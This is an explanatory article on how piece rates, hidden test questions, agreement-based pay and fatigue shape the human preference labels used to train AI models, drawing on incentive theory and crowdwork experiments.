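# Performed and typical behaviour in data annotation: how pay, monitoring and fatigue shape training labels

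## How training labels are produced, paid for and checked

Data annotation is the work of attaching human judgements to examples that developers use to train or test artificial intelligence models. Annotators outline cars in photographs, transcribe speech and flag abusive messages. For the language models behind chatbots, they also write sample answers, correct bad ones and pick the better of two replies. A "labeller" is anyone paid to judge, rank, correct or write data for a model, whether their job title is annotator, rater or AI trainer.

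Software now supplies part of the feedback that people used to give, and developers can often check mathematics or programming answers automatically. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, workers on outside data platforms still help to improve them through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. An exchange does not necessarily produce a label, so the number of labels is probably smaller.

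Data labellers work for money, often under time limits, and someone usually checks their work. Each of these conditions could change the labels they give. A labeller who fears failing a check may flag a message she would otherwise let pass. At the end of a long shift, she may let the same message pass because flagging it opens another form. Finding out how often this happens, and whether it alters the finished model, requires both data and a decision about what to compare the labels with.

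### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A developer who wants a chatbot to give better medical information might take a prompt, such as whether it is safe to combine two common painkillers, and have the model write two answers. Answer A is short and firm. Answer B is longer, hedges, and sends the reader to a pharmacist. A labeller reads both and chooses B. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference label.

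Reducing a labeller's judgement to a choice between two answers loses information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) describes early projects in which labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which developers then reduced to A or B for training. The choice also leaves out the labeller's reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, about a similar medical case, that a single comparison does not reveal how much the rater valued caution and how much concision. Nor does choosing B show that B is correct, since both answers may be wrong. B may not even be the less wrong of the two, because a labeller may reward confidence in a false answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

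Labellers cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use their choices to build a stand-in. This is the reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

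Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a labeller picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%, but the chance never reaches 100%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change this chance, so a reward score has no meaning as an absolute measure of quality.

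Training then adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices labellers made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. If A's score is 2 higher than B's and the labeller chose A, the penalty is about 0.13; if she chose B, it is about 2.13, and the training step pulls the two scores closer together. The standard version gives every label equal weight, whether the labeller spent four seconds or four minutes on the choice.

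In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot itself to write answers that score well, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that when the training pushes hard and the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other. For example, if labellers split 55 to 45 in favour of B, the formula puts B's score about 0.2 ahead. In the usual mathematical form of this stage, training multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving B instead of A by exp(β × 0.2), where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. At β = 10, that is a factor of more than seven. A lean of a few percentage points among labellers, whatever its cause, can therefore have a large effect on the chatbot's answers. Some developers leave out the reward model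 and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but this method depends on the same labels.

The formula assumes that everybody's choices reflect a single underlying score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes where this fails. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Different people also want different things, and comparing two answers at a time does not provide enough information to recover who wanted what. The reward model averages over these inconsistencies and differences, as it does over any effect of the labellers' working conditions.

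### Pay, time limits and checks

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey, found that data work is paid by the piece, by the hour or by the project, and that three out of four respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills. That dependence matters as much as the form of pay, because it determines how much a labeller could lose over one answer. Piece rates reward speed. Hourly pay does not do so directly, but many employers set a target time for each task, and on some projects a task that runs past its limit expires and the worker gets nothing for it, as American data workers told AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, in 2025.

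*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple contract that ties part of the pay to a check. The company pays every labeller a base sum, estimates each one's care from a sample of checked items, and adds a fixed bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. It has to estimate care because it cannot see effort, and a label made carelessly can look the same as one made with care.

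The checked items are often hidden test questions, also called golden questions, which have a known answer and are mixed into the ordinary work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that they make up at least 5% of the queue and look like the other items. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, one of the creators labelled about 400 texts to provide the known answers. Each round of work included 100 of these texts, and the project discarded all the labels of anyone who scored below 70% on them. This rule catches people who click at random, but it also gives careful labellers who read propaganda differently from that one creator a reason to start answering as the creator would.

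Agreement scores, which rate a labeller by how often her labels match other people's, need no answer key but raise the same difficulty. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) caution in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that low agreement may only mean that the question is subjective, and that high agreement does not guarantee good labels. Preference labels are hard to check this way because, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Humans Help LLMs*, they typically have no true label; two people may legitimately prefer different answers. Expert review, the usual method in industry, therefore penalises some honest labellers for disagreeing with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a labeller is consistent with herself instead. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, though someone who always picks the longer answer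 would presumably score well.

*Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), a course on combining human labellers with language models, lists time keeping, limits on copying and pasting, anti-fraud rules and regular audits among the tools for managing labellers. A poor result on a check can lead to retraining, a returned batch or removal from the project, which for many means losing the job. Labellers often have to guess what would get them removed. Only 14% of respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Labellers who are unsure of the standards respond to what they believe the employer rewards, and that belief may be wrong.

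### Typical and performed responses

Judging whether pay or checking has changed a label requires an idea of what the label would have been otherwise. A person's typical response to an item is the answer she would give if her pay, her continued work and the effort she might save did not depend on it. A performed response is an answer that reward, observation or fatigue has changed. Both terms depend on comparing the same person's answers to the same item under different conditions.

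A labeller might be asked to rate the harmfulness of the forum message "Somebody ought to teach that landlord a lesson he won't forget" from 1 (harmless) to 5 (a serious threat). Any rating above 1 opens a form with follow-up questions. When she is relaxed and nothing depends on her answer, she reads the message as a tenant letting off steam, with a slightly nasty edge, and rates it 2. When she suspects that it is a hidden test question, she rates it 4, because missing a threat seems more dangerous to her record than being too strict. Late in a long shift, she rates it 1 to avoid the form. Survey researchers are familiar with this last behaviour, called motivated misreporting, in which people choose the answer that spares them extra work.

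The 2 is the typical response, but it may not be the right rating. If the project's guidelines class every hint of violence against an identifiable person as at least a 4, the relaxed answer is a mistake, and worry about the test has produced the better label. Developers pay and check labellers largely to get this kind of improvement. Labellers' most casual responses may be useful to a developer who wants to know what ordinary readers find threatening, but not to one who wants expert attention to detail.

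A second labeller, who once received such messages as a landlord, might give it a 4 with nothing at stake. Both labellers are giving their real opinions, so a dataset that includes both ratings records a real difference between readers. But her 4 can't be distinguished in the dataset from the 4 of the labeller who feared a test.

When a developer combines many labels, the effect of labelling errors depends on whether they share a direction. Random errors, such as misreading a word or hitting the wrong key, are independent between labellers and tend to cancel as labels accumulate. The golden-question paper by Liu and colleagues models them by multiplying the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the labeller's attention. An answer with a lead of 2 wins 88% of the time at full attention, 73% at half attention and 50% at zero, so carelessness in this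 model weakens a preference but never reverses it.

If everyone on the project fills in the same form at the end of the same long workday, many of them will tire and drift towards 1 together. This is a shared shift, a change common to labellers who work under the same conditions, and collecting more labels under those conditions does not remove it. It can even make the quality statistics look better, because labellers who all take the same shortcut agree with one another. Liu and colleagues, in the paper on preference annotators, cite earlier work that put preference noise above 20% in many datasets. That figure does not separate slips from honest differences of taste or from errors that lean one way.

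### Getting at an answer nobody records

Researchers cannot observe the typical response directly, because it is a counterfactual. Without pay, most people would not do the work, and the few who did would still skim to save effort. Asking the same person twice also fails, because by the second time she remembers the item or has become better at the task. Even recording the answer is a mild form of monitoring. Klie and colleagues similarly point out that, for labels in general, researchers can measure how reliably people repeat a label but cannot directly measure whether it captures what it should.

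Most datasets come without a full account of how people made them, which makes it hard to compare labels from hurried and unhurried projects. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 research papers on language processing. The papers mentioned any training of the labellers for 18.7% of the tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%, and they often left out pay. The audit notes that labellers may have been trained even where a paper doesn't mention it. Commercial data are harder still to examine. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it.

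The remaining methods are indirect. Economic theory can show which answers are profitable under a given scheme of pay and checks, though people may not notice the profit or may decline to take it. Randomised experiments come closest to the comparison in the definition. They randomly assign similar people to different pay, monitoring or a different screen, so any sizeable difference in the labels must come from the conditions. However, the results are group averages, usually from a short session with little at stake, and a labeller in her sixth month on a platform may behave quite differently.

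Work logs record the timing and sequence of answers over months of real projects, but people who work late or fast also differ from other labellers in other ways. Labellers can explain why they chose a safe answer, if they remember and feel free to admit it. Technical audits can establish what a platform's software records about them. Other researchers compare commissioned data with traces of ordinary behaviour, such as the requests people type into a chatbot for their own purposes, but the population and the task usually differ as well as the pay. The direct way to test whether pay, monitoring or fatigue affects the model is to train the same model on labels produced under different conditions and compare the results. This test can succeed without anyone knowing what the typical response was.

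## What theory predicts about paid and checked labellers

Economists treat paid labelling as a principal-agent problem. A company (the principal) pays a labeller (the agent) for work whose quality depends on her effort, which the company cannot see. The company first announces what it will pay for, and the labeller then chooses the level of effort that leaves her best off. The company can predict this choice, so it designs the pay accordingly.

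Liu and colleagues apply this model to hidden test questions. Their labeller weighs the value of her pay against the burden of her effort, and each further step of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before. She also dislikes risk, so she would rather have a certain $9 than a 90% chance of $10. The company wants good labels and low wages. The benchmark is the deal it would make if it could observe effort directly. Real schemes generally do worse, and the shortfall is what the company loses by having to rely on checks instead.

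### A bonus for passing

In one version of the model, the labeller attends to an item with probability θ and answers according to her real judgement; otherwise she guesses. On a two-choice item with a clear answer, she is right whenever she attends and half the time when she guesses, so her overall chance of being right is (1 + θ)/2.

Suppose the company hides ten such items in her work and pays a $10 bonus if she gets at least eight right.

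| Share of items she attends to | Chance of a right answer on each | Chance of passing | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% | $0.55 |
| 20% | 60% | 17% | $1.67 |
| 40% | 70% | 38% | $3.83 |
| 60% | 80% | 68% | $6.78 |
| 80% | 90% | 93% | $9.30 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $10.00 |

Extra attention raises the average bonus most in the middle of the table. Going from 40% to 60% attention adds almost $3, while going from 80% to 100% adds only 70 cents. If every 20 points of attention takes effort that the labeller values at $1.50, she does best at 80% attention, guessing on a fifth of the items. If she values that effort at $2.50, no level of attention earns enough to justify it, and she does best to guess on every item and take the 5% chance of a bonus. A somewhat harder task or a somewhat smaller bonus can therefore turn a fairly careful labeller into one who doesn't try at all.

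The size of the stake matters just as much. If she would lose an account worth $200 to her by failing the test, the last step in attention is worth about $14, and she attends to everything. The model predicts slack only where the labeller has little to lose, which may not be true of people who live on platform work.

Checking more items helps less than ordinary statistics suggests, because the standard calculation assumes that the labeller's attention is fixed. On that assumption, someone who attends to 80% of items fails the ten-item test 7% of the time, but fails a test of 100 items with a pass mark of 80 less than once in a thousand. A labeller who knows the rules will notice that on the longer test she can attend to fewer items and still probably pass. With the same bonus and the same $1.50 cost, and free to choose any level of attention, she would attend to about 82% of items when there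 are ten checks, 74% when there are 100 and 66% when there are 1,000. As checks are added, her attention falls towards 60%, the level at which her average score equals the pass mark. The company can raise the pass mark, but she would then attend just enough to keep her average score a little above the new mark, where bad luck can still fail her.

Because she stays close to the mark, her result remains uncertain over many more checks than it would if her effort were fixed. Liu and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome. They prove that, under the best bonus scheme that keeps her at the effort the company wants, the variance shrinks at the rate Θ(1/√(n log n)), where n is the number of checked items and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The company's shortfall shrinks at the same rate, since a labeller who dislikes risk wants extra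 pay for the chance of failing after good work. Going from 100 checks to 200 removes only about a third of the shortfall. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty would fall exponentially, and doubling the checks could cut a 1-in-100 chance of failing to about 1 in 10,000.

The form of the payment also matters. In their companion paper on preference annotators, Liu and colleagues show that if pay rises in proportion to the score, the shortfall falls as 1/n, so doubling the number of checks halves it. No other scheme reduces it at a faster rate. Bonuses looked better in earlier theory because it let workers choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, which a test can easily tell apart, whereas a real labeller can always skim slightly more. All these rates depend on the labeller's dislike of risk. If she cared only about her average pay, a single check would in theory be enough, provided the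 company could make the reward large enough.

In this model, low effort only adds random choices to the data. The model doesn't cover a labeller who saves time by always picking the answer on the left, which would bias the data in one direction.

### Choosing the hidden questions

The ten-item example used questions with undisputed answers, which are rare in preference data. When the choice between two answers is close, a labeller's agreement with the expert who checks the work is almost no evidence of effort. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing A. By the formula in the companion paper, a fully attentive labeller then matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for one who flips a coin. If both chances are 90%, the attentive labeller matches 82% of the time.

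Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels to assess one labeller with reasonable accuracy. If she produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford that much checking might as well have the experts do the labelling. Liu and colleagues' self-consistency check, which gives the labeller some items twice, is cheaper and also more informative if she doesn't recognise the repeats. An attentive labeller might repeat her answer 95% of the time, while one who guesses repeats it half the time.

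In the golden-question paper, Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for hidden tests from the theory. The answers should be as certain as possible, for the reason just given, and the tests should look like the ordinary items and come from the same distribution. If the labeller can spot the tests, her best strategy is to answer them carefully and guess the rest, and her test score then doesn't measure the quality of her other labels. The paper recommends using between a few tens and about a hundred test questions, because labellers can exploit a set that is too small. To find candidates, Liu and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by how certain a reward model was about which one people prefer, then tried the questions on 90 paid participants. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

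The two criteria conflict, because the pairs that a reward model ranks most confidently are not typical, and an experienced labeller may learn that an unusually obvious pair is probably a test. The test may also be circular. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, it may be "certain" about some pairs because one answer is longer, and the test would then reward labellers for favouring length too. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidate pairs, which should catch some of these cases.

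### Paying for agreement

A company without a reliable answer key can pay labellers for matching one another. Suppose a labeller earns 10 cents if her label matches that of another labeller picked at random. She thinks a message is harmful but expects 70% of the others to call it harmless. An honest answer earns her 3 cents on average, while answering "harmless" earns her 7.

She has read the message carefully and judged it harmful, but the scheme pays her to report the opposite. The other labellers who found it harmful have the same incentive. If they all follow it, the 30% minority disappears from the data and the agreement score rises to 100%. This does the most harm when a minority has noticed something that other people missed.

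Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same temptation on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreeing with that buyer would lead her to keep quiet about her own. A hidden test question with a disputable answer can have the same effect on a labeller.

Matching can also spoil labels without making any of them false. The classic case is the ESP game, an online game introduced in 2004 in which people labelled images for fun. Two strangers saw the same picture, could not communicate, and scored points when both typed the same word. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 pictures. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played and the game had collected over 50 million labels (Jain and Parkes, 2013, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*).

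In Jain and Parkes's model, each player first decides whether to think only of the most common words for a picture or to search more widely, and then decides what order to type them in. When every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to think only of the most common words and type the most common first, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This is still a player's best strategy if her partner searches more widely, provided the partner also types common words first. A picture of a heron on a jetty will probably be labelled "bird", which is true but of little use to anyone searching for herons.

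The labels players produced fit this prediction. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) criticises the game for encouraging "obvious" labels that are easy to predict from earlier ones. To counter this, the game gave each image a list of taboo words, usually its most frequent labels, that players could not enter (*A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, 2016). Players seem to have entered synonyms instead. In data from Google's version of the game, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Weber and his co-authors wrote a program that played using only the taboo words, not the image. Jain and Parkes report that it matched its human partner 81% of the time on images with at least one taboo word.

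Points should then depend on which word the players match on. In Jain and Parkes's model, if players prefer matching on rare words to matching on common ones, typing the common words first is never worthwhile. Under further conditions on word frequencies and points, searching widely also becomes an equilibrium. Google awarded more points for more descriptive labels, but Weber and his co-authors judged the difference too small, and the labels remained full of colours, synonyms and generic words. ESP players competed for points and a place on a scoreboard, so labels can drift towards the obvious even when players aren't paid.

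### Making honesty pay

Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction, a way to compare labellers with one another without punishing those in the minority. The company turns a labeller's report into a forecast of what another labeller will say, then pays her according to how well the forecast predicts the other labeller's actual report. It scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true probabilities. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

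Take the labeller who finds a message harmful and expects 70% of others to call it harmless. Suppose that someone who finds it harmless expects 90% of others to agree. If the labeller reports "harmful", the company forecasts a 70% chance that the next label is "harmless", and her expected score is

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61.

If she reports "harmless", the company forecasts 90%, and her expected score is

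0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76.

She earns more by reporting honestly, even though she expects most people to disagree with her, because a false report would commit her to a forecast she thinks is overconfident. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself if she trusts the company to do it. The company can add a fixed amount so that nobody owes money. It can also multiply all the scores until they cover the effort of reading the message, and honesty will still be her best choice.

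The proof needs strong assumptions. The company must know how often labellers form each impression and how well one labeller's impression predicts another's, and the labellers must share these beliefs. They must also care only about their average pay and expect everyone else to be honest. These assumptions may be roughly right for ratings of a mass-produced toaster. But preference labels come from people with different tastes judging answers that nobody has seen before, so the company would often have to guess the numbers that its payments depend on.

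The psychologist Drazen Prelec removed part of this burden in 2004 with a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how often other people will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of labellers call the message harmful when the average prediction was 16%, "harmful" scores well, while "harmless" scores badly at 70% against a predicted 84%. The scheme rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. The company no longer needs to know what labellers believe, though the theory still assumes that they started from the same beliefs. Labellers must now give both an answer and a prediction for every item, and the guarantee relies on having many respondents, whereas labelling projects often collect only a few labels per item.

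The truth serum has worked in at least one kind of test. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the made-up items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Prelec and two colleagues later used a related idea to combine answers after they were collected, choosing the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. MIT News reported that this produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses. A developer could use that method to correct a shared mistake without changing anyone's pay, but would still have to collect the predictions.

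A more basic weakness of peer prediction is that people can earn more by all giving the same answer than by all being honest. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which customers rate a plumber and are paid only if their rating matches another customer's. They earn $1.54 for matching on "good" and $2.62 for matching on "bad". With these payments, a customer who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Given the paper's figures for how often the plumber does good work, customers earn about $1.40 on average if they are all honest. But they each earn $1.54 if they all always say "good", and $2.62 if they all always say "bad". Theorists call these uninformative equilibria, because no customer can earn more by answering differently alone and the ratings contain no information about the plumber.

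Researchers have proposed several repairs. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least four others and pay more for matching all but one of them, so unanimous reports no longer earn the most. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) modifies the scheme for two-choice signals so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) leaves the uninformative equilibrium in place, but participants after the first earn nothing in it.

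Such repairs have a limit when the company does not know what labellers believe. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for a large class of schemes honesty cannot then earn strictly more than certain agreed relabellings, such as everyone swapping "harmful" and "harmless". In practice, labellers would have to conspire to do this, and anyone who read a few of the labels would notice.

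*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) raises a more realistic worry, that people may do better by coordinating on some unintended signal than by telling the truth. In preference labelling, that signal could be the length of the two answers. Everyone can see it at a glance and almost everyone will agree on it, so labellers would not need to conspire. Their labels would vary from item to item, as honest ones do, so a company that looked only at how well the labels matched could easily mistake agreement about length for agreement about quality. Theory does not settle how often this happens, and the same paper cites one study in which uninformed play did not seem to be a problem.

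### When the score covers only part of the job

Labellers usually have several things to check in each task. For example, a labeller comparing two medical answers may need 20 seconds to check that each follows the formatting instructions and ten minutes to check that the recommended dose is right. A reviewer can confirm the formatting at a glance but will rarely recheck the dose.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs of this kind, in which two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only one. Stronger pay for the measured task draws effort away from the other. In the most extreme version of their model, effort is equally tiring on either task, and the worker will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage, divided between the tasks as the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, moves all her effort to it. If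 the employer needs both tasks done, the flat wage is better than the bonus.

For the medical answers, the result means that a bonus for catching formatting errors may lead the labeller to check doses less. She and everyone else on the same bonus would then tend to choose the tidier answer. The result also implies that paying in proportion to a score is efficient only if the score covers what the company wants. But not every pair of tasks competes in this way. If the labeller has to read both answers closely to judge their format, she may notice a wrong dose as she reads, and a bonus for one task would then improve the other.

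### Fatigue, misunderstanding and pride

In Liu and colleagues' model, the labeller is equally likely to attend to each item, although the companion paper lists exhaustion as a common cause of poor labels. A labeller who attends to everything in the morning and to 60% of items in the last hours of a shift may have the same average as one who attends to 80% all day. Hidden tests spread evenly over the day would give the two similar scores. But the first labeller's errors fall mostly on the items that come late, and a larger bonus may not improve her work much if she is too tired to concentrate.

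A labeller who has misread the guidelines can work carefully and still fail checks, and the company will think she was careless. Higher rewards or penalties may only lead her to apply the wrong rule more consistently. The theory also assumes that she knows how the company will check her work and what counts as passing, but most of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not find their employer's standards completely clear. A labeller who doesn't know the pass mark can't aim to do just enough to pass, so she may work harder than the model predicts, or choose the safest answer on every item that looks like a test.

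Some people also do careful work because they would be ashamed not to. The principal-agent model can count pride as a reward for effort, but its predictions then depend on how much pride each labeller has and on whether a bonus strengthens or weakens it. Miller and colleagues mention that more than half of the eBay transactions in a large 1999 sample drew feedback, even though leaving it took time and helped only other people. They also mention that staff at Slashdot, a news site where users earned "karma" points for moderating comments, noticed some ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. A model that treats effort only as a burden fits those moderators but not the eBay users.

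## Experiments that change how labellers are paid

Most of the randomised experiments on pay took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where "requesters" post small jobs and workers choose among them. A requester who dislikes the work can reject it, in which case the worker earns nothing and her approval rating falls. Many requesters admit only people with high ratings, so a rejection can also keep her from getting later jobs. Even a fixed-price job therefore penalises work that looks bad.

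In two experiments reported in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the payment per task. People who earned more per task completed more tasks but did them no better, as a principal-agent model would predict for a higher fixed price if payment were certain. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them to take more care. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports that workers put in more effort when Mason and Watts paid only for a completed bundle of tasks than when they paid for each task separately.

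In 2011 Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared fourteen financial, social and mixed schemes and found that most of them made little difference to quality. Four of the schemes tied money to performance by rewarding good answers or penalising bad ones, judged either objectively or by agreement with other workers. Of these four, only the penalty for disagreeing with others produced results that differed significantly from the control group's. Workers facing that penalty may have read more carefully or merely guessed what others would say. Both improve the score when most people get the answer right, so the result does not show which the workers did.

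The bonus was also tiny, at three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. In 2013, Ming Yin, Yiling Chen and Yu-An Sun tried much larger bonuses, between four and 32 cents on a base of one cent, and found that the size of the bonus did not affect quality. But every group in their study could earn a bonus, so it could not show whether offering one improves quality.

### Why bonuses sometimes work

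*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports a series of experiments run to explain these mixed results. In the largest, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Every worker was guaranteed 50 cents. One group was offered no bonus, another was paid an extra dollar regardless of performance, and a third was paid the extra dollar only for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

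Workers with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. The unconditional dollar had the same effect, which contradicts Mason and Watts, but the requester paid everyone $1.50, compared with an average of 97 cents under the conditional scheme.

The experiment also tested how much the fear of rejection mattered. The researchers told half the workers in each group that they would be paid as long as they found one mistake, and there was always one near the top of the page. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Worry about losing 50 cents and a little reputation therefore affected the work about as much as the offer of a dollar. This test is one of the closest in these experiments to measuring a typical response, because the guarantee removed most of what depended on the answer. However, workers could still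 save effort by doing a worse job.

Ho and colleagues explain both results by adding the worker's beliefs to the usual model. She chooses the quality of work, q, that maximises

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is what the work costs her in effort. The two probabilities are her own estimates of the chance that work of quality q will earn each payment. Suppose she thinks a quick read has an 80% chance of being accepted and a careful one 95%. On a 50-cent job, reading carefully adds 7.5 cents to her expected pay; on a $1.50 job, it adds 22.5 cents. If she values the extra trouble at 15 cents, she will read carefully only on the better-paid job. If the requester guarantees payment, careful reading earns her nothing extra at either price. In earlier studies where higher pay made no difference, the tasks may have been easy, or the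 instructions may have left workers in little doubt about what the requester would accept.

Two follow-up experiments varied the size of the bonus and the pass mark for earning it. With the 75% pass mark, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found, but a five-cent bonus did not help. This fits the failure of Shaw's three-cent bonuses. Larger bonuses brought diminishing returns, which may be why Yin and colleagues saw no difference between the bonuses they tested. A dollar bonus also did little when workers had to find every mistake that others found, perhaps because some decided they had no chance and gave up.

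The wording of the pass mark mattered more than its level. One group had to find at least five mistakes, and another had to find 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article contained only 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were almost the same, but the 25% group found 1.9 more. Workers in that group did not know how many mistakes there were, so the result fits the idea that labellers work harder when they don't know exactly what they need to pass, at least when the task is to find something plainly wrong.

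Some tasks did not respond to bonuses at all:

| Task | Workers | Result of offering a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | 1.3 more found, out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | More correct answers than under any other payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant difference |

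Ho and colleagues suggest that a bonus improves work only on tasks where more effort produces a better answer. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In the two transcription tasks, people who took longer did no better. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the words in the speech task, but a dollar bonus apparently doesn't help someone make out a word in an unfamiliar accent. The evidence comes from only four tasks, and people who take longer may differ in other ways from those who hurry, but requesters can test the idea in a small trial. They may need to, because intuition is a poor guide. In tutorial notes called *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, one of Ho's co-authors recalls that the team often guessed wrongly which tasks would benefit from extra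 effort.

### Clear rules and a £3 bonus

A developer can also spend money on better instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions alongside pay. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and asked them to judge whether the building entrance in each of 100 photographs was barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

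Participants received one of three sets of instructions at random. The full rules allowed no steps except a doorstep or kerb of up to two centimetres, and required ramps to have a handrail. The incomplete rules left out the two-centimetre limit and the handrail requirement. The third set, which lawyers would call a standard, required only that a wheelchair user be able to get in without another person's help. Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if they labelled eight out of ten randomly chosen photographs correctly.

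People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the standard. The bonus had a much smaller effect. People who could earn it averaged 80.1%, compared with 78.2% for those who could not. The bonus increased the time spent on each photograph by 27%, while the full rules increased it by 15% compared with the standard. People with the full rules also reported trouble with fewer photographs, and 56% of them said the instructions helped a lot, compared with 43% of those with the standard.

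The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with it. This fits the finding that bonuses work where effort can improve the answer. A labeller can't learn that the answer key requires a handrail by looking at a ramp for longer, but if she already knows, another second may be enough to notice that the handrail is missing.

The bonus was also a weak incentive for an average participant. Someone who labels 78.2% of photographs correctly has about a 62% chance of passing a check that requires at least eight correct labels out of ten. Raising their accuracy to 80.1% increases that chance to 68%, which adds about 17p to their expected bonus. It is harder to judge whether £3 seemed a lot, because Laux and colleagues describe the base pay as £4.50 for the study, but their instructions to participants say £4.50 an hour. At the hourly rate,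 the bonus was worth 40 minutes' pay for less than five minutes of labelling.

The large effect of the rules also needs careful interpretation, because one of the researchers had produced the answer key by applying the same full rules. Participants who received them were in effect told how their work would be marked. A participant given the standard might decide that most wheelchair users could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and be marked wrong. Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building guidance and that labellers' personal views should not count in judging accessibility. That is a good reason for a developer to issue the rules, but the experiment measures how well people applied a particular definition, not whether they became better at recognising entrances that wheelchair users can get through.

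Participants also made mistakes more often on entrances that the key classed as inaccessible. People with the standard were right about only 60% of these, compared with 76% for people with the full rules. On accessible entrances, even the least accurate group was right 86% of the time. Vague instructions had shifted participants' answers in the same direction, towards calling entrances accessible.

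A larger study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), also found that a performance bonus had no consistent effect among 2,784 people checking labels suggested by software.

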